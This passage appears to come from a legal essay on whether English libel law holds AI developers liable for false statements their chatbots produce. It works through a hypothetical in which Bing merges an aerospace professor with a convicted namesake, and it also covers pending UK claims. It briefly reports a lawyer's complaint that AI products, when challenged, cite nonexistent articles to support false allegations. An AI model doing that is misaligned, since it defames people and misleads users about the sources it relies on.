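If the correction comes immediately after the accusation, nobody who has read both sentences could think that the professor had gone to prison, even though the reply would still contain a clumsy "However". A vaguer sentence, such as "Some sources may refer to a person with a similar name", would not tell the reader which details belonged to whom, and a judge might still find that there were grounds to suspect the professor.

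Microsoft would probably win even if 900 words about Battle's degrees and business separated the accusation from the correction. *Charleston* requires the court to assume that the reader reaches the end. Lord Nicholls's warning about buried corrections and Sharp's view that a reader gives more weight to what is prominent would both help Battle, but those arguments are strongest against a correction that only softens an allegation. A plain statement that the prisoner is a different man removes the allegation entirely.

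That would be unfair to Battle if most users stopped after the first paragraph, but the same could be said of *Daily Mail* readers, and Vince still lost his libel claim. Why the software produced 900 words makes no difference either. A developer could even benefit from long answers that end with a correction.

#### Behind a link

The real summary came close to this version. Battle's complaint, as quoted by Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, describes a notice that the summary "was generated using AI based on multiple online sources". Readers could use the "Learn more" links to find the original information.

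In *Poulter* and *Falter*, Nicklin thought it safer to assume that a reader opens a link if the text tells them to. Microsoft could argue that its notice told readers to do this. But the notice only told readers how to find the sources if they wanted them, and the summary made sense without them. A court would therefore probably disregard the linked page. The correction would then not be part of what the hypothetical reader read, so *Charleston* would not apply.

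Even a reader who opened the Wikipedia page would have had to work out the mistake from a middle name, a different spelling and a biography that mentioned no aerospace teaching. In a podcast interview, Volokh suggested that someone who saw separate stories about Jeffery and Jeffrey in ordinary search results might realise that they were two people, whereas the software had merged them. Microsoft would have a better argument if it displayed the title "Jeffrey Leon Battle, convicted 2003" beside the disputed sentence, without requiring a click.

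#### After a follow-up question

If a user reads the accusation, asks "Is that really the same man?" and then receives the correction, the correction comes too late for the first reply. The software had already communicated a complete accusation, and the ordinary reasonable reader cannot have read a sentence that did not yet exist. In *Charleston*, the House of Lords could blame readers who missed the explanation because it was there for anyone who read on, whereas a user who never asks the follow-up question has not skipped anything.

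A later correction in a conversation could remove a defamatory meaning, as a later update did on the Essex Police web page. The first reply would be defamatory when it appeared, but someone who later received the complete conversation would read the accusation and the correction together. The correction would also reduce the harm, because the original user would learn that Battle was innocent.

UK Human Rights Blog reports a complaint by the Belfast libel lawyer Paul Tweed that AI products, when challenged, often support a false allegation by citing newspaper articles that do not exist. If a follow-up question about Battle produced such a reply, that reply would be a fresh libel.

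#### Under the text box

A line like "AI can make mistakes" counts under *Charleston* because it is on the screen with the reply. But like the warning in *Walters*, it does not identify the mistake. A warning that "this summary may combine people with similar names" would be more useful, since it describes what happened to Battle. It might persuade a judge to reduce the meaning from guilt to grounds for suspicion. But if the same line appeared under every summary, the reader could not tell that it applied to this one, and the detailed account of one man's career would suggest that it did not.

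#### A photograph of the wrong man

In the last version, the text accurately describes the crime and sentence of Jeffrey Leon Battle, but the software has put the professor's photograph beside it. *O'Shea* would not protect Microsoft, because Morland's exception is for a photograph of somebody other than the claimant. He said that O'Shea would undoubtedly have succeeded if the picture had been of her.

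The text would be a weak antidote because it does not mention the photograph. In the *News of the World*, the text explained why the actors' faces were there. Here, accurate details about the crime would only give people who recognised the professor more reason to think badly of him. Vince had a similar problem with the *Daily Mail*, but readers could see from the name Davide Serra in the second paragraph that the story was about another man. The name "Jeffrey Battle" would instead seem to confirm that the text was about the professor.

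5RB summarises a 1999 Court of Appeal case about a book that showed a man beside a woman said to be a prostitute and wrongly captioned him as Dodi Fayed. The man, by then a family dentist, sued, and the court had to consider whether some readers would recognise him despite the caption. Battle would have a stronger argument that readers would identify him, because the name in the text was so close to his own.

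If the software had generated a face that happened to look like the professor's, Microsoft could argue that it was in the same position as the *Sunday Mirror*. That argument would be weaker if the software had used photographs of him to make the picture, because the resemblance would not be a coincidence.

### The prompt and the rest of the conversation

Lord Bridge's reader and the judge both knew where the newspaper article ended, but a conversation with a chatbot can continue for weeks, and its meaning can depend on what the user wrote.

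If a user asks for a thriller in which an aerospace professor called Battle turns out to be a terrorist, the reply is fiction to that user. But if the user then copies one paragraph into an email to Battle's employer, the employer, who has not seen the request, may well take it as fact. The court would treat the email as a new publication and judge it by what the employer could see. The user would be the obvious defendant, because the user sent the paragraph without the request that showed it was fiction.

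A prompt can also contain the allegation, as in "Battle went to prison for treason. Write a short biography of him." If the reply repeats the allegation as fact, the repetition rule prevents the developer from defending it on the ground that the user said it first. The reply may do little harm if its only reader is the user, who already believed the allegation, but it becomes dangerous when it reaches someone else.

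Earlier messages raise a harder question. If the user asked for fiction on Monday and returned to the same conversation on Friday to ask, "Where does Battle teach?", a judge would have to decide whether the ordinary reasonable reader still had Monday's request in mind. Warby's approach to neighbouring tweets in *Monroe v Hopkins* seems suitable. Under it, the previous message would usually count as context and a message from three weeks ago often would not, even if the software still uses it to generate the reply.

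Developers and other companies often give a model standing instructions that the user never sees. An instruction to "treat every name as fictional" might explain why a reply was false, but it could not change what the reply meant to someone who did not know about the instruction.

Users can even decide where the text ends, because many chatbots display a reply as they generate it and let the user stop it partway. If a user stops it after "eighteen years in prison", the correction that would have followed never appears. Under *Charleston*, a court treats a reader who stops partway through an article as having read the rest, but the rest of this reply doesn't exist. A court would have to judge the unfinished text, although the developer could argue that a reasonable reader knows an interrupted answer may be missing something important.

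### A different text for each reader

Everyone who bought the *News of the World* that Sunday received the same article, but two people who ask a chatbot the same question may receive different replies.

Suppose 1,000 people search for Battle, and 700 receive the false summary, 250 receive it with an immediate correction, and 50 receive an accurate account. A court could give each version its own single meaning without departing from the rule in *Charleston*, and Battle could sue over the version that defamed him. Microsoft might point out that 300 readers were not misled, or argue that *Charleston* forbids a court to divide readers into groups. But Lord Bridge refused to divide the readers of a single text according to how much of it they had read, whereas the 700 here never received the correction.

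The same reasoning would prevent Battle from combining outputs. If one reply stated that "Battle" was a terrorist, without identifying him further, and another described the professor's career, he could not join them into a single accusation unless a reader had seen both.

The single meaning rule is harder to justify when only one person reads a reply, because the court could ask what that person understood. But the objective test still has a purpose. Without it, liability would depend on whether the reader happened to be suspicious or naive, and witnesses would have a reason to exaggerate.

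Small variations create a more practical problem, because Battle would normally have to set out the exact words he complains of, and he may have no record of what other people saw. One user might read that he "was sentenced to eighteen years", another that he "served a long sentence for sedition", and a third that he "has been linked to terrorism". The first two mean much the same, but the third might mean only that there are grounds to suspect him.

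The serious harm test in section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 applies to the publication of *a statement*. If a court treated each of 700 slightly different summaries as a separate statement, a developer could argue that none of them had caused enough harm by itself, even if together they had ruined the professor's career. Grouping outputs that convey the same allegation would be more sensible. Section 8 uses a similar idea for the one-year time limit, which generally runs from the first publication of a statement to the public, even if the publisher later repeats one that is "substantially the same". Under that rule, Battle might be too late to sue if the same error came back more than a year later.

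### Who chose the layout?

The whole-publication rule is fairest when one publisher controls both the damaging passage and the correction. The *News of the World* chose its headline, photographs and text, and its editor could see how they looked together before printing them.

A developer's model may produce both sentences about Battle, but another company's app may show only the first 200 characters, or a voice assistant may read out only the opening. The user may also have asked for "one sentence, no caveats". In each case the court would judge the words that reached the reader, because the ordinary reasonable reader cannot take account of a correction that someone else removed. But the developer could fairly say that its own text was harmless, which would make the app's owner the more natural defendant even though it did not write the accusation.

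Generated text is also less likely to contain a correction than the article in *Charleston*. The newspaper had to describe the fake pictures in order to expose them. Software that could tell the two Battles apart would not need to merge them and then explain the mistake, because it could simply write that there are two men with similar names. Specific corrections will therefore tend to be missing when people need them most, usually leaving only a general warning. An exception arises when a user asks about a rumour, because the reply has to mention the allegation in order to deny it.

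### English claims so far

UK Human Rights Blog reported in November 2025 that no UK court had given judgment in a defamation claim over AI-generated content. In July 2026, Tedone still described the identity of the publisher as an open question. By contrast, in June 2026 Volokh described two claims in American courts, which he counted as the eighth and ninth of their kind there.

Tweed is reportedly preparing a group action in the UK against technology companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon. He argues in part that chatbots produce new material and so are not covered by section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013, which gives a website operator a defence if it did not post the statement itself. Binns and Edwards report a scholarly consensus that language models are not platforms and should not have platforms' defences. Tweed's argument looks sound for Bing's summary, since no user posted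 it. He has also asked Parliament to legislate, which suggests that he does not think the existing law is enough.

The UK Human Rights Blog article predicts that courts will be reluctant to leave a claimant with a good case without a remedy. This is plausible, although the English judge in *Designtechnica* was willing to do something close to that. Brabners also treat *Walters* as one of the few examples worldwide, so English lawyers are predicting the law from a small number of foreign cases, most of them at an early stage.

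Jess Asato's claim against xAI is the English case most likely to produce a ruling on a developer's responsibility, though it is not a libel claim. Asato, a Labour MP, sued in the High Court on 3 June 2026 over sexualised images of her that users had made with Grok, including a video of her being chloroformed. She relies on misuse of private information and data protection law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* describes the case as apparently the first English claim about intimate deepfakes made without consent, and reports that similar claims may follow.

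The company, now called SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports its argument that "reasonable and sensible persons" would understand the images still available to be fictitious and implausible. The company had removed others, including the video. It also says it did not determine what users typed. Asato replies that the company admits it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls.

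The argument about reasonable viewers resembles the libel test, but it would not help a company in Microsoft's position much even if it succeeded. People may recognise an outlandish picture as invented because of what it shows, but a sober paragraph about a professor's degrees and prison sentence contains no such clue. The dispute about prompts could matter more. If the court holds SpaceXSI responsible for images that users specifically requested, a developer would find it harder to disclaim responsibility for an accusation that a user had not requested. But the court would be applying privacy and data protection law, so a libel claimant would still have to prove that the developer was a publisher.
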